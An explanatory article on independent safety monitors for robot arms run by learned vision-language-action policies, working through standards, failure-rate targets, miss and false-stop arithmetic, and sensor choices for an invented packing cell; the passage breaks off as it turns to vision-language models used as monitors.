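# Independent safety monitors for robots run by learned policies

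## What a safety monitor is and why learned robot policies need one

A safety monitor is a system that checks the space around a robot for danger and can stop, slow or change the robot's movement. It is separate from the software that decides how the robot moves. Factories have long used simple monitors, such as light curtains that halt a machine when somebody breaks the beam.

A conventional industrial robot repeats a path that an engineer wrote, so the people who build a work cell around it know where the arm will go. A growing number of robots instead run a learned policy, a trained neural network that turns camera images and other sensor readings into movements, so no engineer writes the path. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) dates the breakthrough to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a language model trained to output robot actions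 directly. Researchers call such networks vision-language-action models, and companies now sell them. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) announced a service that lets customers upload their own data, adapt a model and run it on their robots from the cloud. A month later, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest model of this kind.

Nobody can yet show in advance that a learned policy will behave safely around people. A monitor is a way to do without that proof, because if the monitor works, it matters much less what the policy was about to do. The difficulty is then to establish what can be guaranteed about the monitor, since missing a person is not acceptable.

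### An example cell

The running example is an invented packing cell. A fixed arm packs boxes under a learned policy and moves at up to 1 m/s. Workers come in ten times an hour to bring goods or take boxes away. Each time a person enters the monitored area and the monitor has to act counts as one entry.

The cell has a camera-based person detector, a laser scanner and a safety controller. The detector is a second neural network that detects people in images. The scanner sweeps a beam across the floor area and measures the distance to whatever the beam hits. The controller is the computer that receives the sensor signals and commands the stop. Unlike the camera detector, the scanner and the controller are safety-rated, meaning that their makers designed and assessed them under a functional-safety standard, with a stated limit on dangerous failures.

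### How a learned policy produces a movement

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent policy, a neural network with about five billion parameters. The network takes in up to four camera views with a few seconds of history, the positions of the robot's joints, and a text instruction such as "peel vegetables". It outputs an action chunk, a list of 50 consecutive commands. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of these before the network supplies a new chunk. A simple controller drives the joints towards each commanded position in turn, 50 times a second on most of the robots and 20 times a second on the UR5e, an industrial arm.

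Twenty-five commands at 50 per second take half a second, during which an arm moving at 1 m/s travels 50 cm. On the UR5e, the same 25 commands take 1.25 seconds. A person who steps in just after the cameras take their pictures may not affect the arm's movement until the next chunk arrives. Computing that chunk also takes time, and Ai and colleagues trained the model to cope with delays of up to 240 milliseconds. According to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), robots typically execute chunks either open-loop, without correcting them against new images, or by averaging overlapping chunks to reduce jitter.

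The chunk comes out of a procedure called flow matching, which starts from random numbers. *ScaleVLA* (2026) gives the mathematics. Take a chunk *A* from a demonstration of the task, and a chunk of pure noise *ε* of the same size. Mix the two, with *τ* running from 0 to 1:

*A*^τ = (1 − *τ*)*ε* + *τA*

At *τ* = 0 the mixture is all noise, at *τ* = 1 it is the demonstration, and the direction from the noise to the demonstration is *A* − *ε*. The network receives the mixture, the camera image features and the robot's state, and learns to predict that direction. Training lowers the average squared error of this prediction over the data. When the robot is running, there is no demonstration, so the network starts from fresh noise and follows its own predictions to produce a movement in a few steps, four in *ScaleVLA* and five in π0.7.

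*Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) points out that when the scene, the network's weights and the solver are fixed, the initial noise alone determines the chunk of actions. The same scene can therefore lead to different movements on different runs, so one good run doesn't show what the arm will do next time. Training also averages the error over many examples, so a situation that makes up one in a million of them adds almost nothing to the average, however badly the network handles it.

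### Why a high success rate sets no limit on rare dangerous actions

Developers usually report how often a policy finishes its task, but not how safely. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured both in *SafeVLA-Bench*. They ran each of 18 policies 800 times on a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks and checked every run against limits such as 200 newtons of contact force, 5 mm of displacement for an object the robot should have left alone, and 15 degrees of tilt for an object it was carrying. Fifteen of the policies succeeded more than 90% of the time but broke at least one limit in 18% to 28% of their runs. On a set of kitchen tasks, the success rates of five policies ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, while the share of safe runs stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%. *SafeStage* (2026) uses the term "unsafe success" for completing a task unsafely.

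These percentages do not measure danger to people. The simulated scenes contained no people, and pushing a salt shaker 6 mm counts as a violation. On one kitchen task, every successful run of every policy broke a limit, which may well be the fault of the task. But the results do show that finishing a job is a poor guide to whether the robot finished it safely. In the tabletop runs, the force spikes typically lasted a single control step and built up very little beforehand, so a monitor that waits for contact force to rise would have almost no time to react.

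People add a further difficulty because, as Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) note in *HABIT*, developers usually collect robot training data with nobody else in the workspace. They recorded 164 hours of demonstrations with a person at the same table, then compared policies trained with and without a person present. In tasks where human and robot worked side by side, such as packing boxes, collisions were the main failure. Training on the new data reduced collisions substantially, but the way the robot's operators responded to people mattered. In an early version of the data, operators paused the arm when someone approached, and the resulting policy frequently hit the person. After operators began pulling the arm back instead, the policy learned to move out of the way.

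Better training makes learned policies safer, but it doesn't remove the need for a separate monitor. Fan and colleagues also raised one policy's share of safe runs from 85.0% to 90.8% by training it to prefer safe successes over unsafe ones. Neither this result nor Song and colleagues' guarantees a limit on how often a policy will fail. Song and colleagues ran 20 trials per condition. If a policy completes 20 trials without a collision, its true collision rate could still be as high as 14% per trial, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 trials without a collision, the upper bound is 0.3%. In the packing cell, if each entry is like one trial, that still allows a collision about every 33 hours. These bounds hold only if the trials resembled later use, with the same lighting, clothing and ways of reaching into a box.

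Formal proof is not currently available as a substitute for a safety monitor. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park et al., 2026) sorts the evidence on robot manipulation into formal guarantees, statistical support and empirical findings, and judges the formal support weak for long tasks that involve contact. It counts reliability as evidence of safety only when it relates to a definite hazard. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2026), whose tests include steering around human hands, calls the safety of these models under strict constraints "largely unverified".

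### Detection, evaluation, reaction

A monitor has a much smaller task than a policy that, for example, packs boxes. It only has to determine whether somebody is in danger and act if so.

Engineers split any such safety function into three steps. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes them for a cell at Siemens. A light curtain across the open side senses that someone has come through (detection). A fail-safe industrial controller determines that this requires a stop (evaluation). The robot then comes to a standstill and stays there until an operator resets it (reaction). That robot was a humanoid, for which the last step poses a separate problem. In the packing cell, the scanner detects, the safety controller evaluates, and the arm's drives and brakes react. All three steps have to work, and in time, because even a very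 good detector is useless if the stop signal doesn't reach the arm.

Since the policy's path is unknown, the safe assumption for the cell's designer is that the arm may go anywhere within its reach, at any speed its limits allow.

The monitor may itself be a learned system. *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to predict how likely a collision is and how soon it would happen. When the risk gets too high, the arm retreats to a recent safe position and the policy tries again. This cut hazard cases by roughly 70%, but the rest remained, and the reduction may not be the same elsewhere. General-purpose models do worse. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) tested whether three of them could tell from images if a robot was clear of its surroundings, touching something or about to touch something. The best scored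 56%. Like the policy it checks, a learned monitor can work well on average with no guaranteed limit on its failures, so the packing cell has a laser scanner as well as a camera.

### Stopping, and other ways to share a space

In most cells the reaction is a protective stop, which a protective device triggers automatically, for example when a scanner detects someone entering. An emergency stop requires someone to notice the danger and press the red button. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table*, which lists the safety functions of the company's robot arms, warns that the emergency stop is "not to be used for safeguarding because it requires a manual action". Ding and colleagues likewise treat it as a supplement to the automatic protection. The two stops also differ in whether the motors keep their power afterwards, which engineers describe with stop categories.

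ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* is the international standard for industrial robot cells, better known by its number, ISO 10218-2. Its 2025 edition deals with emergency, protective and normal stops in separate clauses. As Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) reports, this was the first major revision since 2011, and it absorbed an older specification on robots that work alongside people. The standard covers four established ways of sharing a space:

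- In monitored standstill, the robot stands still while a person is in the shared space, and a safety function checks that it does not move.
- In hand guiding, a person leads the arm directly and it moves only as that person directs.
- Speed-and-separation monitoring keeps the robot slow enough, or far enough away, that it can stop before a person reaches it.
- Power and force limiting allows contact between robot and person but keeps the force and pressure below limits for the human body.

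The packing cell relies mainly on speed-and-separation monitoring, because the arm should keep working whenever people are far enough away.

### Putting numbers on failure

The usual measure of a safety function's reliability is PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to act when needed, so a fault that only halts the robot does not count.

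Two grading schemes rest on this measure. The standard ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels (PL) from a to e, with e the strictest. IEC 61508 and IEC 62061 use safety integrity levels (SIL). The grades that matter most for robots are these:

| Performance level | Corresponding SIL | PFH (per hour) | One dangerous failure, on average, every |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL c | SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
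| PL d | SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours |
| PL e | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours |

A million hours is about 114 years of continuous running, so engineers calculate a PFH instead of measuring it on a single machine. They start with failure data for each component, then account for the circuit's redundancy, the share of dangerous faults its self-checks catch, and its resistance to common-cause failures, in which one event disables both halves of a redundant pair.

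The probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) of a safety function is the sum of the PFH values of its steps. Ding and colleagues quote a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop in which detection contributes about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour and evaluation 5 × 10⁻⁹. Universal Robots rates each safety function of its arms at performance level (PL) d, with a PFH below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. If the Siemens design is connected to one of these arms, the total is at most about 1.9 × 10⁻⁷. Detection and evaluation are good enough for PL e on their own, but the complete function is PL d, and the arm accounts for nearly all of the total.

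### Misses and false stops

A PFH calculated from component data covers equipment breakdowns, but a camera-based detector can also fail when nothing is broken. For example, the network may classify the floor as empty when a worker is crouching behind a stack of boxes or wearing a jacket the colour of cardboard. A second measure is therefore needed to count misses. A miss is any entry on which the monitor fails to act in time, for whatever reason, including when it stops the robot too late.

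Misses are easiest to count per entry, but PFH is measured per hour, so a per-entry figure can make a detector look better than it is. At ten entries an hour, a detector that catches 99.9% of people misses someone every 100 hours on average. That rate is 10,000 times the upper limit of PL d.

The opposite error is a false stop, in which the monitor intervenes when nobody is in danger. For example, the camera network mistakes a coat on a hook for a person, and the arm halts. False stops don't injure anyone directly, but they waste packing time, and a crew that sees the arm freeze for no reason several times a shift has a motive to bypass the monitor. Making a detector more sensitive generally reduces misses but increases false stops, so a miss rate is of little use for judging a detector without the false-stop rate at the same setting.

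## Setting the failure rate the system must meet

Before choosing sensors, the cell's designer uses a risk assessment to decide how reliable each safety function needs to be. For machinery, this assessment follows the general standard ISO 12100. It results in a required performance level, or PLr, for each function.

### From hazards to a required performance level

The assessment starts with the people the arm could hit. In the packing cell, these are the workers who bring goods and take boxes away, the technician who clears a jam, the cleaner and the occasional visitor. ISO 10218-2 is for workplaces that restrict public access and admit only working adults, so a factory that leads school classes past the arm needs more than this standard. The standard covers misuse that the integrator, the company that builds the cell, can reasonably foresee (ISO, 2025). That would surely include stepping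 over a low barrier to fetch a dropped box.

The designer then asks how badly the arm could hurt these people. At 1 m/s it may only bruise a shoulder, but it could also crush a hand against the table or strike an eye, so the cell's safety requirement has to be based on these more serious injuries.

ISO's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems* (2023), the current edition of ISO 13849-1, gives the order of remedies: make the machine itself less dangerous, then add safeguards such as sensors, then inform users about the remaining risk. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) describes a new class of weak robots, Class I, with at most 10 kg of moving mass, a top speed of 250 mm/s and a maximum force of 50 newtons. Their safety functions need only reach PL b. A Class I arm would move at a quarter of the packing cell's speed, so the owner prefers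 to pay for safeguards.

An annex of ISO 13849-1 offers a way to find the required performance level for a safeguard that depends on the control system. It uses three judgements, which SICK, a maker of safety sensors, defines in *Determination of Required Performance Level (PLr)*. An injury is slight if it normally heals, and serious if it is normally irreversible or fatal. Exposure is either rare or short, or else frequent or long. Avoiding the harm is either possible under specific conditions or scarcely possible.

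| Injury | Exposure | If people can avoid harm | If they scarcely can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Rare or short | PL a | PL b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | PL b | PL c |
| Serious | Rare or short | PL c | PL d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | PL d | PL e |

In the packing cell the injury could be serious, and a person entering every six minutes is frequent exposure, so the choice between PL d and PL e depends on whether the person could avoid the harm. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German accident insurers, lists five factors for judging this. Avoidance is scarcely possible if the danger arises too fast, leaves no room to get away or is hard to perceive. The other two factors, unskilled workers and a complicated machine, count only in combination with other unfavourable factors.

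It is harder to claim that workers can avoid a robot run by a learned policy, because they cannot get to know its path as they would a conventional robot's. Someone bent over a box has little room to dodge in any case. A cautious designer would therefore arrive at PL e.

The method assumes that the hazardous event will occur. A designer may lower the required level only by showing that the event is unlikely, and then by only one level. DGUV notes that the designer must now justify and document this step, although the new edition no longer explains how to estimate the probability. ISO accepts that any such method gives varying results because the criteria are subjective. Two competent assessors could well choose PL d and PL e for the same cell, and the failure-rate limits of those levels differ by a factor of ten.

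### The default levels for robot cells

For robots, designers need this general method only where the robot standard, ISO 10218-2, sets no level. That standard covers one type of machine, so its provisions take precedence over those of general standards such as ISO 13849-1.

The 2011 edition required PL d with category 3 for safety functions more or less across the board. Category 3 means redundant channels, so that a single fault does not disable the function. The 2025 edition has largely dropped this blanket rule and sets a level for each function, as IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains with these examples:

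| Safety function | What it must achieve | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | All hazardous machine functions cease | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | The hazardous functions that the protective device controls cease | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Enabling function, required only under certain conditions | A protective stop when the operator releases a hand-held switch | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | Speed stays within a set limit of at most 250 mm/s | PL d or SIL 2 |

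The emergency stop gets the lowest level of the four, which fits its role as a supplement to the automatic protection. Designers can adopt the defaults or use a fuller, documented risk assessment to justify departing from them. The standard provides tables for severity, exposure, probability of occurrence and avoidability for that assessment, according to SICK's *More safety for humans and machines* (2025). ISO's table of contents marks the annex on safety function performance as normative, meaning binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard, although IBF Solutions describes the annex with the defaults as informative.

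Part 1 of the standard, which covers the arm itself, has changed too. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, reports that it now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in 2011. According to Ferraro and colleagues, manufacturers can now meet PL d with a PFH below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ instead of using category 3, which allows a single channel with automatic testing. The Universal Robots arms, at less than 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, are within that limit.

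The packing cell's protective stop therefore needs PL d, which means a PFH below 10⁻⁶. This requirement is less strict than the cautious result from the general method. A designer who thinks the policy's unpredictability makes the cell worse than a typical one can still choose PL e.

The designer records the choice in a specification for each function. DGUV's list of contents for this specification includes the event that triggers the function, the required reaction, the PLr, the permitted response time, how often people will trigger the function, and the conditions for restarting. The list does not include the share of people that the sensor must recognise.

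### Equipment faults and recognition failures

That omission reflects what a PFH measures. ISO's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems* (2026), a technical report on calculating it, works from the component data, redundancy, self-checks and common causes described earlier, and from the years of service. For a single channel without self-checks, the PFH is simply one divided by the average time to a dangerous failure. If the camera and its computer together fail dangerously once in 100 years on average, that gives

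PFH = 1 / (100 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

This is just outside PL d. The calculation does not include how well the neural network recognises people, so replacing the network with a program that always outputs "nobody there" would not change the PFH.

Functional-safety standards address design mistakes, which they call systematic failures, mainly by prescribing how engineers must work. For software, this means written requirements, reviews and tests at each stage. This process suits code in which an engineer wrote every rule and a colleague can check it, but nobody wrote the rule that a trained network uses to tell a crouching person from a box. ISO 13849-1 permits artificial intelligence in safety functions, but its software clause "does not address additional specific requirements necessary for AI technology". IEEE's *Safety of Machinery* (2023), a critical presentation on the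 new edition, objects that the standard allows the technology without giving any guidance on using it.

Standards for sensors address the problem more directly. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2019), a specification for sensors that protect people, warns that the general standards give too little guidance to prevent a sensor from failing to detect a person in certain environmental conditions. It includes a table of minimum probabilities of a correct decision for sensors that people trigger often. CENELEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026), a draft that would turn the specification into a full standard, keeps such a table and counts a sensor as having failed dangerously if it cannot act within the stated response time. Voting on the draft closed in May 2026.

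### From failures per hour to misses per entry

To compare a detector with the PL d limit, the designer has to convert misses per entry into dangerous misses per hour:

*h* = *n* × *m* × *c*

Here *h* is the number of dangerous misses per hour, *n* the entries per hour, *m* the share of entries the detector misses, and *c* the share of misses that are dangerous. The cautious assumption is that every miss is dangerous, so *c* = 1. With ten entries an hour and a limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous misses an hour, *m* can be at most 10⁻⁷, or one entry in ten million. The cell would have to run continuously for 114 years to reach ten million entries. The detector considered earlier misses one entry in 1,000, which is 10,000 times the allowed share.

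Even a miss rate of one in ten million is slightly too high, because it leaves none of the allowance for the rest of the safety function. If the arm uses 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ of the allowance, the detector may miss only one entry in about 12 million.

The number of entries matters much more for misses than for equipment faults. A scanner with an undetected fault is still broken when the next person enters, which happens within minutes at either ten or twenty entries an hour. Misses depend more on the number of entries because each entry carries its own risk of a miss. With one entry per eight-hour shift, the detector could miss one entry in 125,000 and still meet the limit of 10⁻⁶ an hour.

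Not every miss leads to an injury, of course. The arm may be at the far end of its reach, or the worker may step back in time. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) puts a number on this for a system that predicts where a person will move. A dangerous event requires both a failed prediction and contact with the robot, so its probability is

*P*(dangerous) = *P*(failure) × *P*(contact, given failure)

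The researchers count failed predictions in test recordings. They then replay each failed prediction in simulation, with the person at random positions around the robot and the robot at a random point in its task, and count the contacts. Each of the two rates they multiply is an estimate with its own confidence level, so 95% confidence in the product requires about 97.5% confidence in each rate.

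If one miss in ten led to contact in the packing cell, the detector could miss one entry in a million and still pass. If one miss in 100 led to contact, it could miss one entry in 100,000. The detector that misses one entry in 1,000 would pass only if no more than one miss in 10,000 led to contact.

Random placement could make this factor look too favourable, because it hides any tendency of the detector to fail more often in dangerous positions. A camera is probably most likely to overlook someone who is crouching or leaning into a box, and that person may also be closest to the arm and least able to see it coming. The paper recommends positions that mirror real use, with many close to the robot, but moving the detector's failures to random places would still hide such a tendency.

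A designer can also count the same advantage twice. The choice of performance level already accounts for exposure and avoidance. If the designer chose PL d instead of PL e because workers can step clear, the designer cannot then use that same ability to justify nine misses out of ten. CENELEC's *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2024), a report on the reasoning behind such methods, lists the logical independence of the parameters as a general principle.

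Developers usually test detectors on single images, which requires one more conversion. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) works through an example from aviation, in which a network has to detect a certain sign while an aircraft taxis. The safety analysis allows a probability of non-detection below 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. The system looks at *n* images and needs at least *x* hits to confirm the sign. If *p* is the chance of missing it in one image, the chance of missing it altogether is

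*P*(miss) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), with *i* running from *n* − *x* + 1 to *n*

Suppose the packing cell's camera takes five images of each person before the arm has to start braking, and the detector must detect the person in at least three of them. To miss no more than one entry in ten million, it can miss a person in at most about 0.2% of images, which sounds achievable.

However, the formula treats the images as independent. Five images taken within a fraction of a second show the same person in the same pose and the same cardboard-coloured jacket, so a network that fails on one will probably fail on the others. In the worst case, all five fail together and the detector misses 0.2% of entries, or about one person every 46 hours. The designer therefore needs a miss rate measured on whole entries.

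### How much credit to give the learned monitor

If the learned detector is the only protection, it must miss no more than one entry in ten million. The designer's main choice is how much of the required risk reduction to attribute to the detector, which engineers call giving it credit.

If the learned detector gets no credit for reducing risk, its miss rate needs no proof, but the scanner, the safety controller and the arm's stop function must reach PL d by themselves. The designer must prove that they do, and that the scanner covers every way a person could reach the arm. The learned detector may only add stops. It must not be able to cancel a scanner stop, shrink the scanner's field, raise the speed limit or restart the arm, and the designer must show that a detector crash or wrong output does not affect the certified layer.

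False stops still matter because they give people a reason to defeat safety functions, and ISO 13849-1 now requires designers to minimise such reasons. The larger problem is lost work. The scanner cannot distinguish a person from a pallet truck, so the arm stops for both, and an uncredited detector may not override the scanner. This is the main commercial reason for crediting the detector. For the packing cell, which already has a safety-rated scanner, giving the detector no credit is still by far the easiest option to justify.

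To claim partial credit for the detector, the designer has to prove that it protects people on the occasions when the certified layer fails. Suppose the certified layer reaches only PL c and fails dangerously up to 3 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour. To bring this down to 10⁻⁶, the detector would have to protect two out of three of the people whom that layer fails to protect. Even a detector that misses only one entry in 1,000 may fall short of this, because both layers use the same controller and brakes. If the fault is in either of these, the arm will not stop even when the camera detects the person.

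The detector might instead cover a gap in the scanner's field. If one entry in 1,000 comes through the gap, or one every 100 hours, the detector may miss one in 10,000 of them. This calculation depends on how people behave as well as on the network. If workers start using the gap as a short cut for one entry in ten, the permitted miss rate falls to one in a million.

Full credit puts the learned detector inside the safety function. The designer then has to prove the miss rate of one in ten million, or one in 12 million after the arm's share, for all the people, clothing, lighting and postures that the cell will encounter. The camera and computer also have to reach PL d as equipment, which the single channel calculated above does not. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* calls a bounded PFH "necessary but not sufficient" for a performance level. The designer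 must also satisfy the requirements on architecture and software development, and ISO 13849-1 has no AI-specific rules to follow. Gathering this much evidence is hardly worthwhile for one packing cell, though it might be for a manufacturer that sells the same detector to thousands of sites.

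## Detecting people: certified sensors and learned classifiers

Safety-rated sensors usually react to anything large enough that enters the monitored area, whether or not it is a person. A learned classifier, such as the neural network that processes the packing cell's camera images, estimates whether the object in view is a person. This could prevent many of the cell's stops, but it also adds a new way to miss somebody.

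### Sensors that react to any object

| Device | What it measures | Example rating | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | Whether something interrupts a row of light beams between two posts | PL e | Anyone already past the beams |
| Laser scanner | Distance to the nearest surface, along a beam that sweeps one plane | PL d | Anything above or below that plane |
| Time-of-flight camera | Distance at every pixel, from the travel time of light pulses | PL c | Transparent objects and anything outside its field of view |
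| Ultrasonic sensor | Echoes of high-pitched sound | PL d | Small objects, and objects far off to the side |
| Radar | Echoes of radio waves, and the speed of whatever returns them | PL d | People who keep very still |

The packing cell's scanner covers a single horizontal plane a little above the floor. It detects the legs of anyone who walks in, but not a person's arm reaching over the plane from outside. New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety* describes the same limit on mobile robots. The article promotes a competing sensor, but the limit is not in dispute. A light curtain detects a worker only while they are breaking its beams, so a cell that uses one needs a restart interlock, which keeps the robot arm stopped until somebody presses a reset button.

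A time-of-flight camera covers a volume instead of a slice. The camera described in SICK's manual *safeVisionary2* (2024) sends out pulses of infrared laser light and times the reflections to measure a distance for each of 512 × 424 pixels, 30 times a second. It switches off its safety output if anything appears inside a protective field that the designer has defined. Its range is 1 m for detecting a hand, 1.6 m for an arm, 2 m for a leg, and up to 4 m for a whole body in an extended mode.

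The camera's PFH of 8 × 10⁻⁷ falls within the range for PL d, but SICK claims only PL c because a performance level also depends on the device's design. IEC 61496, the standard for such sensors, sorts them into types. This camera is Type 2, and Type 2 sensors can be rated no higher than PL c. The packing cell's protective stop needs PL d, so the designer could not rely on this camera alone.

Ultrasonic sensors have a longer history in robotics but a modest reputation. According to Vision Systems Design's *3D Ultrasonic Sensing Technology Could Boost Robot Safety Performance*, conventional ones cover a cone of only 10 to 45 degrees, track one object at a time and give false readings because of echoes. Pepperl+Fuchs' *Serviceline Industrial Sensors* describes an older, safety-approved system whose sound field spreads ±17° in one plane and ±5° in the other.

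Sonair's *ADAR One* (2026), the data sheet for a newer sensor, lists a field of view of 180° by 180°, PL d and a PFH of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The safety function detects a torso up to 3 m away. It detects a leg up to 2.5 m away within 60° of straight ahead, up to 1.5 m away between 60° and 80°, and not at all beyond 80°. The data sheet has an entry for a hard cylinder at least 30 mm thick but none for a hand or an arm, which matters in a cell where people reach into boxes.

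The sensor's certificate, exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026), defines the safety function as detecting "persons, body parts or hazardous objects larger than the device's detection capability", so it does not cover distinguishing people from objects. The data sheet also limits the demand rate to four an hour, while the packing cell has ten entries an hour. This limit matters for a single-channel sensor because its self-tests have to find a fault before the next person arrives. The designer would have to ask Sonair whether the rating still holds at ten entries an hour.

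Radar works in the dark and through dust. *Kamera, Lidar oder Radar* (2026), a comparison of robot sensors, assigns movement detection to radar, part recognition to cameras and distance measurement to laser sensors. Radar has difficulty detecting a person who is standing still, because only slight movements such as breathing distinguish the person's echo from that of the furniture. Several makers sell radars rated for machine safety, and development continues. idw's *Integrated radar sensors enable safe and flexible environment sensing* (2026) presents a 79 GHz sensor for driverless transport vehicles that combines two synchronised radar chips.

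### Why designers want to recognise people

InternetUA's *Нова система машинного зору відкриває шлях до спільних робочих зон* (2026) reports that stopping and restarting a conventional robot after somebody enters its area can take up to ten minutes. If every restart took that long, ten entries an hour would leave the packing cell no time to run. The figure comes from coverage of a company that sells an alternative, and most restarts are surely quicker. Even one-minute restarts would stop the cell for ten minutes of every hour, though, and each box or cart that slid into the scanner's field would add to that.

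Sensory Robotics combines 3D machine vision with other sensors in its SR-1 product, which surrounds the robot arm with virtual safety zones that change as workers and machinery move. SR-1 has a PL d certificate, so a vision system can reach that level. According to InternetUA, the assessors examined how SR-1 reacts to equipment failures, faults in its safety functions and various dangerous situations. The PL d grade does not measure what share of people the system would miss.

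A designer can make the arm stop only when the classifier recognises a person, but then a worker it fails to recognise gets no protection. Alternatively, the arm can stop for everything except what the classifier recognises as a box or a cart. An unrecognised worker would then still stop the arm, and the dangerous error would be mistaking a worker for either object.

Ignoring only known goods is probably the safer rule, because a doubtful image leads to a stop. However, it causes more false stops and needs a dependable sensor to detect that something is there. It can also fail when a worker pushes a cart into the cell, because the classifier may correctly recognize the cart and cancel the stop despite the worker. Under either rule, the classifier cancels stops that the scanner alone would have triggered, so its errors can make the cell less safe.

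### From image to stop signal

Suppose the packing cell's camera takes ten images a second. Each image goes through the same steps:

1. The computer scales the image to the size that the network accepts.
2. The network outputs a list of rectangles, each with a score between 0 and 1 for "person".
3. The software discards every rectangle whose score is below a threshold, for example 0.5.
4. A confirmation rule determines how many images must contain a person before the arm stops.
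5. The computer changes its signal to the safety controller, which commands the stop.

For the last step, engineers normally have the computer send a continuous "clear" signal and stop sending it when somebody appears. The arm stops whenever the signal is lost, so a cut cable or a crashed computer also stops it.

The network's score can be read as a probability only if tests on images from the cell show that a score of 0.9, for example, is right nine times out of ten. The threshold, which sets the balance between misses and false stops, therefore has to be found by testing.

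Zhang, Chong and Youcef-Toumi (2023), in *How Does Perception Affect Safety*, used a threshold of only 0.1 in their experiments. They also derived how a detector's accuracy and speed together affect the chance of a collision. For an arm and a hand on a collision course,

*P*(collision) = (1 − *r*)^*m*, with *m* = *L* / (*vT*), rounded down

Here *r* is the recall, the share of images containing a person in which the network finds that person. *L* is the distance the arm and the hand can close before it is too late to react, *v* is the speed at which they close it, and *T* is the processing time per image. *m* is therefore the number of chances to detect the hand.

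If a robot and a person are closing at 1 m/s with half a metre left, a network that takes 0.1 seconds per image has five chances to detect the person. At a recall of 90%, the probability that it misses all five times is 1 in 100,000. A network that takes 0.25 seconds per image has only two chances, and at the same recall the probability that it misses both times is 1 in 100. It would need a recall of 99.7% to match the faster network.

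The rectangle may also be in the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues estimate the error from the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the true and predicted rectangles share, divided by the area that they cover together. For a hand with a safety radius *s*, the shift in each direction is

*b* = *s* (1 − √(2·IoU / (1 + IoU)))

If *s* is 10 cm and the IoU is 0.5, the shift is 1.8 cm along each axis, or 2.6 cm diagonally. The designer has to subtract this shift from the distance available.

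To gain speed, the researchers processed only the region around the last detection. This cut the network's computing time by up to 30%, and in one model it lowered the average collision probability in critical situations by about 11%. They tested the method on videos of single objects, of 18 kinds in all, but not in a robot cell, where it might miss a second person who enters outside the region. Zhang and colleagues also state that the formula assumes errors in successive images are independent.

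### How many images must agree

Independence matters most for the confirmation rule, which is meant to suppress false stops. At ten images a second, the network processes 36,000 images an hour. If it wrongly reports a person in one in 10,000 empty images, and a single report stops the arm, the cell has 3.6 false stops an hour, or about 29 in an eight-hour shift, which no crew would tolerate.

Suppose the arm stops only after three reports in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance of three together is 10⁻¹², and a false stop happens about once in 3,000 years. However, waiting for two more images delays the stop by 0.2 seconds, during which the arm can travel another 20 cm.

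Real false alarms, like real misses, are not independent, because a coat on a hook will still resemble a person 0.1 seconds later. If a tenth of the false alarms come from things that stay in view, the cell has a false stop about every three hours. That is a large improvement on 3.6 an hour, but still far more often than if false alarms were independent.

Confirmation also makes the detector miss more people, even when the errors are independent. Take a network that misses a person in 0.2% of images and has five images in which to act:

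| Reports needed in five images | Share of entries missed, if errors are independent |
|---|---|
| Any three | 1 in 12.5 million |
| Three in a row | 1 in 500 |

A rule that needs three detections in a row within five images cannot trigger in time if the network misses the person in the middle image, because every run of three includes it. At ten entries an hour, the cell would miss somebody every 50 hours. Requiring detections in any three of the last five images avoids this. It prevents false stops nearly as well, allowing roughly one in 500 years on the same optimistic assumption.

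Safety-rated cameras involve a similar choice. SICK lists a response time of 55 ms for its camera with one measurement, plus 34 ms for each additional measurement. The default is two measurements (89 ms), and the maximum is 16 (565 ms). In its manual, SICK recommends using as many measurements as the available distance allows in places with strong light sources or reflectors.

### Vision-language models as monitors

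A vision-language model gives text answers to written questions about an image, so a developer can set up a monitor by writing a question instead of collecting training images. A preprint from August 2026 tests this approach on a small tabletop arm with one fixed camera.

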